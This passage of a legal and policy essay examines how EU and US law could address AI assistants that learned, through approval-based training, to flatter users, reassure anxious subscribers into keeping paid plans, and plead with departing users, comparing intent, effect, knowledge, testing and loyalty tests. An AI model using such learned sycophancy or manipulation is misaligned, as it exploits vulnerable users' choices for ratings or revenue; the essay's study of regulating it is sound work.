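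The company might argue that the reply didn't affect the average anxious subscriber, since most would have made the same choice without it. If the reply never drives anyone away, then out of every 100 anxious subscribers, 40 would have stayed anyway, 40 cancel regardless, and only 20 stay because of it. But according to the directive's preamble, the average consumer test "is not a statistical test", so courts have to judge what a typical reaction would be. A reply that changes the decisions of a fifth of the group could be enough, though the directive gives no figure.

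A claim of aggressive practice is harder to prove. The assistant has some power over her, because she confides in it and it can predict how she will respond, but one kind sentence is hardly pressure. The claim would be stronger if she had tried to cancel four times and the assistant had talked her out of it each time.

In *Compass Banca*, the Court also accepted that an authority may impose a cooling-off period once it has found a practice unfair, unless a less burdensome measure would work just as well. An authority could require the company to send her a plain comparison of the plans the next morning, with a link to cancel. This wouldn't remove the habit from the model, but it would let her reconsider her choice without the assistant comforting her.

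### Is staying in a chat a decision?

Many assistants are free, and a companion app might exploit its users only by keeping them talking. The directive covers this if continuing a conversation is a transactional decision. The Court of Justice has read that term broadly. *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) concerned a supermarket that advertised a laptop it didn't have in stock. The Court held that the term covers decisions directly related to a purchase, such as entering the shop.

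The 2021 guidance goes further and gives continuing to use a service, for instance by scrolling through a feed, as an example of a transactional decision. Sending another message to a chatbot seems much the same. If so, EU law protects the decision a departing user makes when her companion chatbot says it has "one more thing" to tell her and she stays for another minute and a half. The authority would not have to show that the lost time injured her, which would be difficult under the US test, but it would have to show that the tactic impaired her ability to make an informed decision. This is easier to show if the companion falsely claims that it will suffer than if it only makes her curious.

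The directive probably doesn't cover the largest loss of the man who puts his savings into a friend's start-up. It applies to how traders promote, sell and supply their products. If flattery keeps him using the assistant, the directive covers that decision. But his investment is in somebody else's company, which the assistant's developer isn't selling.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The AI Act also covers non-commercial decisions. Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans a short list of AI practices. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most of the Act's other obligations barely apply to ordinary assistants. The law firm Goodwin (2025) says chatbots face minimal obligations unless they do something the Act specifically addresses.

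Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

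Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation, whatever technique they use. Here too, the objective or effect must be to distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The word "purposefully" in Article 5(1)(a) makes it unclear whether the article covers a tactic that nobody designed. If the word meant that a person at the company had to choose the manipulation, the article would hardly ever apply to such a tactic. But the article also covers systems that only have the effect of distorting behaviour, and the Act's preamble adds that the company need not have intended significant harm.

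The European Commission (2025) explained its interpretation in guidelines, which it first approved as a draft in February 2025. They are not binding (DLA Piper, *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, 2025). Under the guidelines, a technique is purposefully manipulative if it is designed to undermine people's free choice or objectively aims to do so. They also state that a system can learn manipulation without anyone intending it, because its training data contains many examples of it or because manipulative answers can "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback.

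Williams and colleagues demonstrated that second route with simulated users. So a developer can't safely assume that Article 5 covers only deliberate manipulation, though a court could still disagree with the Commission's reading of "purposefully".

Harm is the bigger obstacle for the woman in Lisbon:

| Element | What Article 5 requires | The anxious subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| Technique, under (a) | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | The unsupported health claim may be deceptive, but comfort alone is harder to classify |
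| Objective or effect | Either is enough | The randomized comparison shows the effect |
| Impaired decision, under (a) | The person is less able to make an informed decision, and decides differently | The informed-choice test shows this |
| Vulnerability, under (b) | Age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation | A long-term anxiety disorder might qualify, but ordinary worry about money probably would not |
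| Significant harm | Actual or reasonably likely | €300 is probably too little, unless she is already in serious debt |

An authority could try to add up the losses of everyone who kept a plan because of the reply. Article 5(1)(a) leaves some room for this argument because it mentions harm to a "group of persons". Article 5(1)(b) mentions only harm to the person or to another person. Even under (a), it isn't obvious that many small losses add up to significant harm.

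The investor's loss of most of his savings is clearly significant, and Article 5 applies to decisions of any kind. But the assistant only agreed with a plan he already had, and it said nothing false. The authority would have to argue that congratulating him was manipulative, that it impaired his judgment, and that he would otherwise have kept his money. A record of one conversation couldn't show all this. The authority's case would be much stronger with evidence that approval training made the assistant congratulate trusting users and caution sceptical ones.

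### Why the dark-pattern ban misses most assistants

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but it applies only to online platforms, which are services that store what users provide and disseminate it to the public at their request. An assistant that answers one person in private doesn't meet that definition. A companion app on which people publish characters for others to use comes closer, at least for that part of its service.

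Article 25 also excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law already covers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls this a gap that legislators left deliberately. Article 25 would therefore add very little for a chatbot that manipulates paying customers, even if the chatbot were a platform.

### What authorities have done about chatbots

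Italian authorities have acted against chatbots several times, but not over a tactic that a chatbot learned from user approval. In February 2023, the data protection authority ordered the developer of the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and to emotionally fragile people. In 2025, it fined the company €5 million, mainly because it lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data and did not check users' ages. The violations concerned data, although the messages the companion used to keep people attached were part of the background.

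The Italian consumer authority, which also brought the *Compass Banca* case, has applied the directive on unfair practices to an assistant's answers. In June 2025, it opened an investigation into DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, for allegedly failing to warn users clearly that its chatbot's answers could be false. It closed the case around the start of 2026, after DeepSeek promised better warnings. However, a general warning would do little to help the anxious subscriber.

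### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that would replace the 2005 directive and apply directly in every member state. The Act would keep the general test and the rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and add specific rules for digital services.

Some of the changes would make a case about learned exploitation easier. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome a clause that treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, which would turn the 2021 guidance on this point into binding law. They also welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances, which the new wording describes as "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment" (quoted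 in EU Internet Law & Policy Blog).

The requirement of gravity comes from the old rule on aggressive practices, and it could exclude many people. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), written for the campaign group EDRi, says that exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble can change how someone responds to commercial pressure. A bad night's sleep may make a person easier to persuade, but a court is unlikely to call it a grave misfortune.

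The proposal would also ban every trader, not just platforms, from designing or operating an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Because the ban would cover operation as well as design, an authority could reasonably argue that it applies to an assistant's words, even if the company claimed that those words are content and that only the buttons and menus around them are the interface.

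An annex would ban ten designs outright, according to Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese summary of press reports on a leaked draft. They include falsely suggesting that people have no alternative, presenting refusal as the wrong choice, and repeatedly asking people to reverse a decision. An assistant could do all three in conversation. If it let the woman in Lisbon believe she had to pay or lose it altogether, it would come close to breaking the first of these bans. The authority might not have to prove that the reply changed anyone's decision.

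Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that companies would also have to remind subscribers before renewals, let them cancel online in a few clicks, and give them access to a human. A reminder would prompt the anxious subscriber to reconsider her plan, though she might well ask the assistant what to do.

### An off switch for addictive features

Article 17, the most disputed part of the proposal, covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and certain AI interactions. According to the reports on the leaked draft, these features include AI systems that simulate a personal relationship to keep people engaged. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and a separate one on children's safety are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative part.

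Article 17 would apply to features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or that it could reasonably foresee having this effect. The foreseeability test could cover a companion that learned from engagement data to plead with users who say goodbye. But the main duty toward adults is to let them switch such features off.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner who presented the proposal, defended this choice by arguing that many adults like these features. Her example, in Ströbele Romero (2026), *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, was the "streaks" that count how many days in a row someone has exercised or practised a language. This is a fair point, because a person who knows she is lazy may want an app that nags her, just as some gym members want a contract that makes it easier to go.

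Critics want the features off by default. Katarina Barley, a Social Democrat in the European Parliament, says it isn't enough to leave users to protect themselves. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens, fears another "stupid cookie banner" that people click away without reading. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered switching such features off for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because of concerns about disrupting business models. She also worries that companies will defend manipulative practices by pointing to the off switch.

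The critics have the better argument about learned exploitation. An off switch mainly helps sophisticated users, because naive ones don't expect to need it. It is also unclear what the switch would turn off. Autoplay is a separate function that an engineer can disable, but a habit of reassuring anxious people is spread through the model that answers all their other questions. A company could instruct the model to be more neutral, but it would have to test whether the instruction worked for the most affected users.

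The proposed KIDS Act of September 2026, on children's safety, is stricter. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that providers of AI companions accessible to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The duty would also cover general chatbots. Roeingh asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time. Ratings that users give at the end of a conversation have the same problem.

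### Costs, evidence and timing

Supporters point to the scale of the harm. The consumer organization BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) puts the financial cost of unfair digital practices at €7.9 billion a year or more. The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the new rules would prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, including the value of lost time, and that companies would spend about €678 million a year to comply.

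In the same assessment, the Commission reportedly estimates that consumers would avoid €88.4 billion in financial losses between 2025 and 2035, or at least €8 billion a year. That looks optimistic, because it roughly equals BEUC's minimum figure for the harm, and rules that rely partly on off switches are unlikely to eliminate all of it. But even a tenth of the estimated benefit would exceed the expected cost of compliance.

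Industry groups question the evidence for the Act. DIGITALEUROPE's *DFA Industry Joint Letter March 2026* (2026) states that the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board found the case for it insufficiently robust. The opinion it cites, from October 2024, concerned an earlier review of existing consumer law, so it did not assess the evidence published with the proposal. The German government reportedly also doubts that a regulation is necessary and would prefer to amend the existing directives.

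The Commission has a practical reason to want a regulation: it can enforce only rules that apply directly, and it wants to handle large cross-border cases itself, with fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. Enforcement by the Commission could matter for assistants because the evidence is in the developer's training records, which a small national authority may struggle to obtain or interpret.

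Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal. The new rules would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls short for redesigning so many websites and apps. Until then, an authority that wanted to help the woman in Lisbon would have to use the 2005 directive.

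## How should the law define exploitation that nobody designed?

Most accounts of manipulation refer to the manipulator's intent, but a tactic that emerged from training may not have been intended by anyone. Lawmakers could look at how a reply affects people's choices, what the developer knew, or whether the developer tested for the risk. The best definition is probably based on effects, comparing what users choose with what they would choose if they had the facts. Penalties should depend on more than effects, because even a careful developer can't foresee all of them.

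### A tactic without an author

*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2016) counts an effort to influence people as manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage their capacity for reflection. Much of this definition concerns the influence itself, but "effort" implies that somebody is trying. When thousands of users click a thumbs-up under flattering answers, none of them is trying to bypass the next user's judgment.

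Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022) comes closer. It describes manipulators as wanting to influence someone without caring whether their method shows that person good reasons. A company that rewards approval without checking why people approve fits this description quite well. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) warns that if liability depends on intention, companies could escape it by using AI. The paper favors objective standards of conduct, like those that already apply to a careless driver who never meant to hit anyone.

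Three cases show how the possible tests differ:

- A retired man is writing a memoir for his grandchildren. The assistant praises every chapter more than it deserves. He knows this and likes it, because it keeps him writing.
- A woman shows an assistant her holiday photographs and asks if she needs a better camera. It tells her that she has outgrown her old one. She gives the answer a thumbs-up and spends $3,000 on a camera that makes no visible difference to her pictures. The developer earns nothing from the sale.
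- An assistant tells anxious subscribers who think about cancelling that they deserve the support. It tells calmer ones about the free version. This is the earlier subscription example without the unsupported health claim.

In each case, training made the reply more common because it scored well, and nobody at the company asked for it.

### What the company intended

Supporters of an intent test can argue that a company that sets out to exploit people deserves harsher treatment than one that does so by mistake. The test is also easy to comply with and wouldn't penalize ordinary warmth. In *Manipulation as Theft* (2022), Sunstein worries that a general legal right not to be manipulated would be vague and too broad, and suggests that lawmakers start by banning particular practices. Requiring intent would be another way to keep the law narrow.

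But the test would be far too narrow here if it required the company to have intended to exploit someone. It would cover none of the three cases, and it would excuse Hanson and Kysar's sellers, who find profitable tricks by trial and error. A regulator could reply that the company did intend to raise its ratings and renewals. That is equally true of the praise for the memoir, so a test based on that intent would cover too much.

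The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires companies to take measures against manipulative techniques "intended to extend interaction" between an AI companion and a minor, such as excessive praise and simulated distress when the user wants to leave. If a companion learned from engagement data to plead with users, it isn't clear whose intention would count. The attorney general might have a stronger case under the next clause, which covers optimizing engagement in disregard of the other prohibitions and doesn't mention intent.

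Evidence of intent would come from staff messages, the assistant's instructions and the design of the reward. The developer holds all of it.

### How the reply affected people's choices

Supporters of an effects test point out that the photographer has lost $3,000 regardless of what anyone at the company intended. They add that an experiment can measure how a reply changes decisions, while nobody can reliably read a model's intentions. The test also gives developers a reason to look for tactics they didn't plan.

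The test needs a limit, though, because if any change counted, it would cover the memoir writer, who writes more because of the praise. A better version, similar to the EU's, covers only replies that impair someone's ability to make an informed choice.

Suppose 50 percent of people in the photographer's position buy the camera after the flattering reply, compared with 20 percent after a neutral one. If only 22 percent buy it when the flattering reply comes with sample pictures from both cameras, most of the extra buyers would not have bought it had they seen the pictures. The memoir writer already knows that the assistant is generous, so telling him would change nothing.

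Even this version is too broad if every effect leads to a penalty. An assistant that misleads one in 100,000 of its 100 million users misleads 1,000 people, and no developer could prevent every such case.

The photographer can't prove the effect by herself, because she saw only one reply. Developers can run the comparison on real users, and outside auditors can run a smaller one on volunteers.

### What the company knew

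A knowledge test would hold a company responsible if it knew, or should have known, what its training rewarded. Supporters can argue that the test is fair to developers, since it excuses accidents nobody could have expected. It also prevents a company from blaming the training process for behavior the company found and left in place.

The test depends on what the company has to know. If it is enough to know that approval training can produce flattery, the test covers the memoir writer. If the company must know about the particular tactic, it can protect itself by not looking. Suppose two assistants treat anxious subscribers in the same way, but only one developer runs an audit, finds the behavior and takes six months to fix it. A test of actual knowledge would penalize only that developer.

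The "should have known" standard is meant to prevent this, but a court then has to decide what a careful developer would have checked. That is fairly easy in the subscription case, because the company has both the conversations and the renewal records and could have compared the replies to anxious and calm customers. But it has no record of what the photographer bought, so it would have had to follow up with users or run an experiment to discover that harm.

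The evidence would include audit results, complaints and warnings from staff, all of which the developer holds. Published research could help show what the developer should have expected.

### What the company tested

Under a process test, a developer breaks the law if it fails to check for a foreseeable risk. Supporters can say that companies then know what to do before they release a model. A regulator can act before anyone loses money, and doesn't have to prove which part of training produced a kind sentence.

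California has adopted much of this approach for children. Its governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, with OpenAI's support (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), from July 2027 companies must assess the risks to children, including foreseeable financial loss, before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. A company that relies only on public benchmarks must explain why it ran no other tests. This is sensible because public benchmarks failed to reveal the targeting in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

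The law also covers severe emotional harm, but only if it is foreseeable harm to "a reasonable child". A company might therefore argue that this part of the definition doesn't cover a chatbot that exploits only unusually dependent children.

Under a process test, a developer can obey the rule by testing carefully and still release a harmful assistant. It can also break the rule by skipping the tests, even if its assistant is harmless. The tests also cover only risks that somebody thought of. A company might check how its assistant discusses the company's own subscription, but never what it tells people about cameras.

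Connecticut asks for measures that "meet or exceed industry standards". If no developer tests for the targeting of anxious users, a company could claim to meet the standard without running such tests. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court rejected a similar defence. Two tugs without working radios had missed storm warnings and lost their barges. The court held the tugs' owner responsible even though owners did not supply radios on most tugs, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A court might have less freedom to reject the defence in Connecticut, where the statute refers to industry standards.

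Process rules cost money too. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a July analysis of a June draft, reports the American Innovators Network's complaint that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. The advantage of process rules is that the developer has to produce the evidence itself, as test plans, results and records of what it fixed. Under the California law, independent auditors check the developer's compliance, but any audit report sent to the attorney general stays confidential.

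### A duty of loyalty

Another proposal is to treat the assistant's provider somewhat like a doctor or lawyer. *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (Balkin, 2016) argues that companies which gather information from trusting users should owe them special duties. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (Richards and Hartzog, 2021) proposes forbidding companies from using data or designing products in ways that conflict with those users' best interests. Assistant providers are good candidates for such a duty because people tell assistants about their debts and marriages.

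The great advantage of a rule against conflicts of interest is that a regulator could enforce it without proving manipulation. If a trustee buys property from the trust for herself, a court can usually undo the sale even if the price was fair. Similarly, the law could forbid developers to reward renewals when they train an assistant to answer questions about cancelling a subscription. The regulator would need to see how the reward worked, but wouldn't need to run an experiment on thousands of anxious subscribers.

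The duty clearly covers the subscriber's case but not the memoir writer's. The photographer's case is harder, because the company has no stake in the camera and gains only a good rating. If wanting good ratings counts as a conflict of interest, then all training on approval is disloyal, including the training that led the assistant to encourage the memoir writer.

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) doubt that a company can be loyal to its users when its directors owe duties to shareholders and its profits depend on holding people's attention. That objection is weaker when users pay for the assistant, but the company's interests still diverge from theirs when they want to stop paying. The objection would apply less to a narrow rule about cancellations than to a general duty of loyalty.

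Loyalty also requires some idea of the user's interests. Benthall and Shekman's *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a design procedure in which the developer identifies the people the system serves, assesses their best interests, and then makes the system loyal to those interests. An assistant that only tries to please the photographer isn't loyal, though it may be obedient.

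| Test | Memoir writer | Photographer | Anxious subscriber | Main evidence and who has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to exploit | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Messages and instructions; the developer |
| Any effect on choices | Covered | Covered | Covered | Randomized comparison; the developer, or an auditor with volunteers |
| Impaired informed choice | Not covered | Covered | Covered | The same comparison, plus a group that gets the facts |
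| Knew or should have known | Covered if general knowledge is enough | Depends on how far the developer should have looked | Covered, because the check was easy | Audits, complaints and warnings; the developer |
| Failure to test | A breach is possible without harm | Probably missed if tests ignore outside purchases | Covered if the developer skipped the comparison | Test plans and results; the developer and its auditor |
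| Loyalty | Not covered | Depends on whether ratings create a conflict | Covered | Design of the reward; the developer |

### What the states have enacted

The first state laws on companion chatbots did not deal with manipulation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a notice if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, and a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The bill defines a companion chatbot partly as a system "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Because this definition depends on what a system can do, the law firm ZwillGen (2025) expects the bill to cover many general-purpose models.

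New York's first law, which appears in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), imposes similar duties but covers systems "designed to simulate" a sustained human relationship. It might not cover a general assistant that picked up this behaviour in training.

On 28 October 2026, New York's governor signed a much stricter law for minors. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bans outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". It defines neither word and requires no proof of intent, effect or harm. The penalty can reach $25,000 per violation. If the memoir writer were 16, the praise he wants could be illegal. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends.

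Yet the same law might not cover an assistant that says nothing flattering but doesn't tell an anxious teenager about a free version. The law does ban using personal matters that a user disclosed in an earlier session, which would limit targeting through memory. But that ban wouldn't apply if the teenager mentioned her anxiety in the same conversation.

Washington's law applies different tests to different techniques. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), in the version that passed the House, requires companies to take reasonable measures against techniques that cause a chatbot to prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. Excessive praise counts if it is "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". Simulated loneliness when a user tries to leave also counts, and that provision doesn't mention design. A plea to stay that a chatbot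 learned in training would therefore be easier to challenge than flattery it learned the same way. Oregon also restricts manipulative engagement techniques, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) objects that the bill is vague and calls for testable rules based on concrete product features. Rules should be testable, but the test has to look at the assistant's replies or their effects, because a habit of reassuring anxious people wouldn't appear on a list of product features.

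| Law | Whom it protects | Rule on flattery or manipulation | What the state or plaintiff has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | All users, with extra duties for known minors | None | A private plaintiff must show injury from a violation |
| New York, 2025 | All users | None | A missing notice or self-harm protocol |
| New York, 2026 | Minors, and adults whose age the company hasn't checked | Bans flattery and sycophancy | The assistant produced such a reply |
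| Connecticut SB 5 | Users the company has reason to believe are under 18 | Requires measures against techniques intended to extend interaction | The measures fell short of industry standards |
| Washington HB 2225 | Known minors, and users of chatbots directed at minors | Requires reasonable measures against manipulative engagement | The company didn't take reasonable measures |
| California SB 1119 | Children, and everyone if the company doesn't determine ages | Requires reasonable measures against disproportionate praise | The company failed in a duty; a child who sues must also show actual harm |

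California came closer to a definition that fits learned exploitation, then dropped it. In the June draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, "sycophantic" meant validating a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of optimizing engagement. Sycophancy was excessive if it was likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or choices. The final law instead refers to praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context". A judge can apply that phrase by reading one conversation, but it concerns the assistant's words more than their effect on the child.

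Earlier versions also included a duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, but this duty is missing from the summary of the enacted law, according to the bill history from CalMatters (2026). The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) had gone further. It would have kept children away from any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviours, but the governor vetoed it. Almost any language model is capable of saying something harmful if a user pushes hard enough, so this test could have covered nearly every chatbot.

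The specific bans on manipulation protect minors. They help an anxious 40-year-old subscriber only if she is in New York or California and the company hasn't established her age, because it must then treat her as a minor.

### Would this be paternalism?

Adults are free to enjoy flattery and to buy cameras they don't need. Officials have biases too, and a developer that fears penalties may make its assistant colder than people want. These would be fair criticisms of a ban on flattery for adults, because it would deprive the memoir writer of encouragement for no good reason.

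An effects test based on informed choice avoids much of this. Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) uses the standard of whether people are better off "as judged by themselves", which also works here. If the photographer sees the sample pictures and still wants the new camera, the regulator has no grounds to object.

*Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticizes this kind of standard for imagining a rational person with consistent preferences trapped inside a biased one. It argues that psychology gives little reason to think such a person exists. The photographer may have had no settled view about cameras for the flattery to distort. She might reject the purchase if she sees the price first and accept it if she sees the pictures first, so whoever chooses how to present the facts could decide the result.

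This problem is serious, but a regulator can measure it in a particular case by testing users with two fair summaries of the facts, one written by the regulator and one by the developer. Suppose half of all users buy the camera after the flattering reply alone. If 22 percent buy it after reading the regulator's summary and 25 percent after the developer's, the wording hardly matters, and the flattery probably led many people to a choice they would reject if informed. If the figures are 22 and 48 percent, the regulator hasn't shown what informed users want, and the developer should win.

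The anxious subscriber could read the facts about the free version and still be too worried to cancel. A regulator could also ask such users again when they feel calmer, but would then have to justify giving the later answer more weight. The standard works even less well for young children, who may not understand the relevant facts. That is a good reason to protect them more directly, but not to ban every compliment.

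### Orders and penalties

Lawmakers can require different proof for different remedies. Proof that an assistant impairs informed choices and leaves people worse off could justify an order to fix it, even if the developer was careful. A fine could also require proof that the developer knew about the problem or failed to run a reasonable test. The fine could be higher if the developer acted intentionally. The June draft of SB 1119 similarly set civil penalties of up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

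Under this arrangement, a developer that tested its assistant carefully but missed the effect on photographers would have to correct it but would pay no fine. A developer that never compared the assistant's replies to anxious and calm subscribers could be fined. To keep developers from avoiding audits, the law could also give them a short period to fix problems they find and report themselves. The developer in the earlier example took six months and might still pay a fine, but its rival that never looked for the problem would pay one too.
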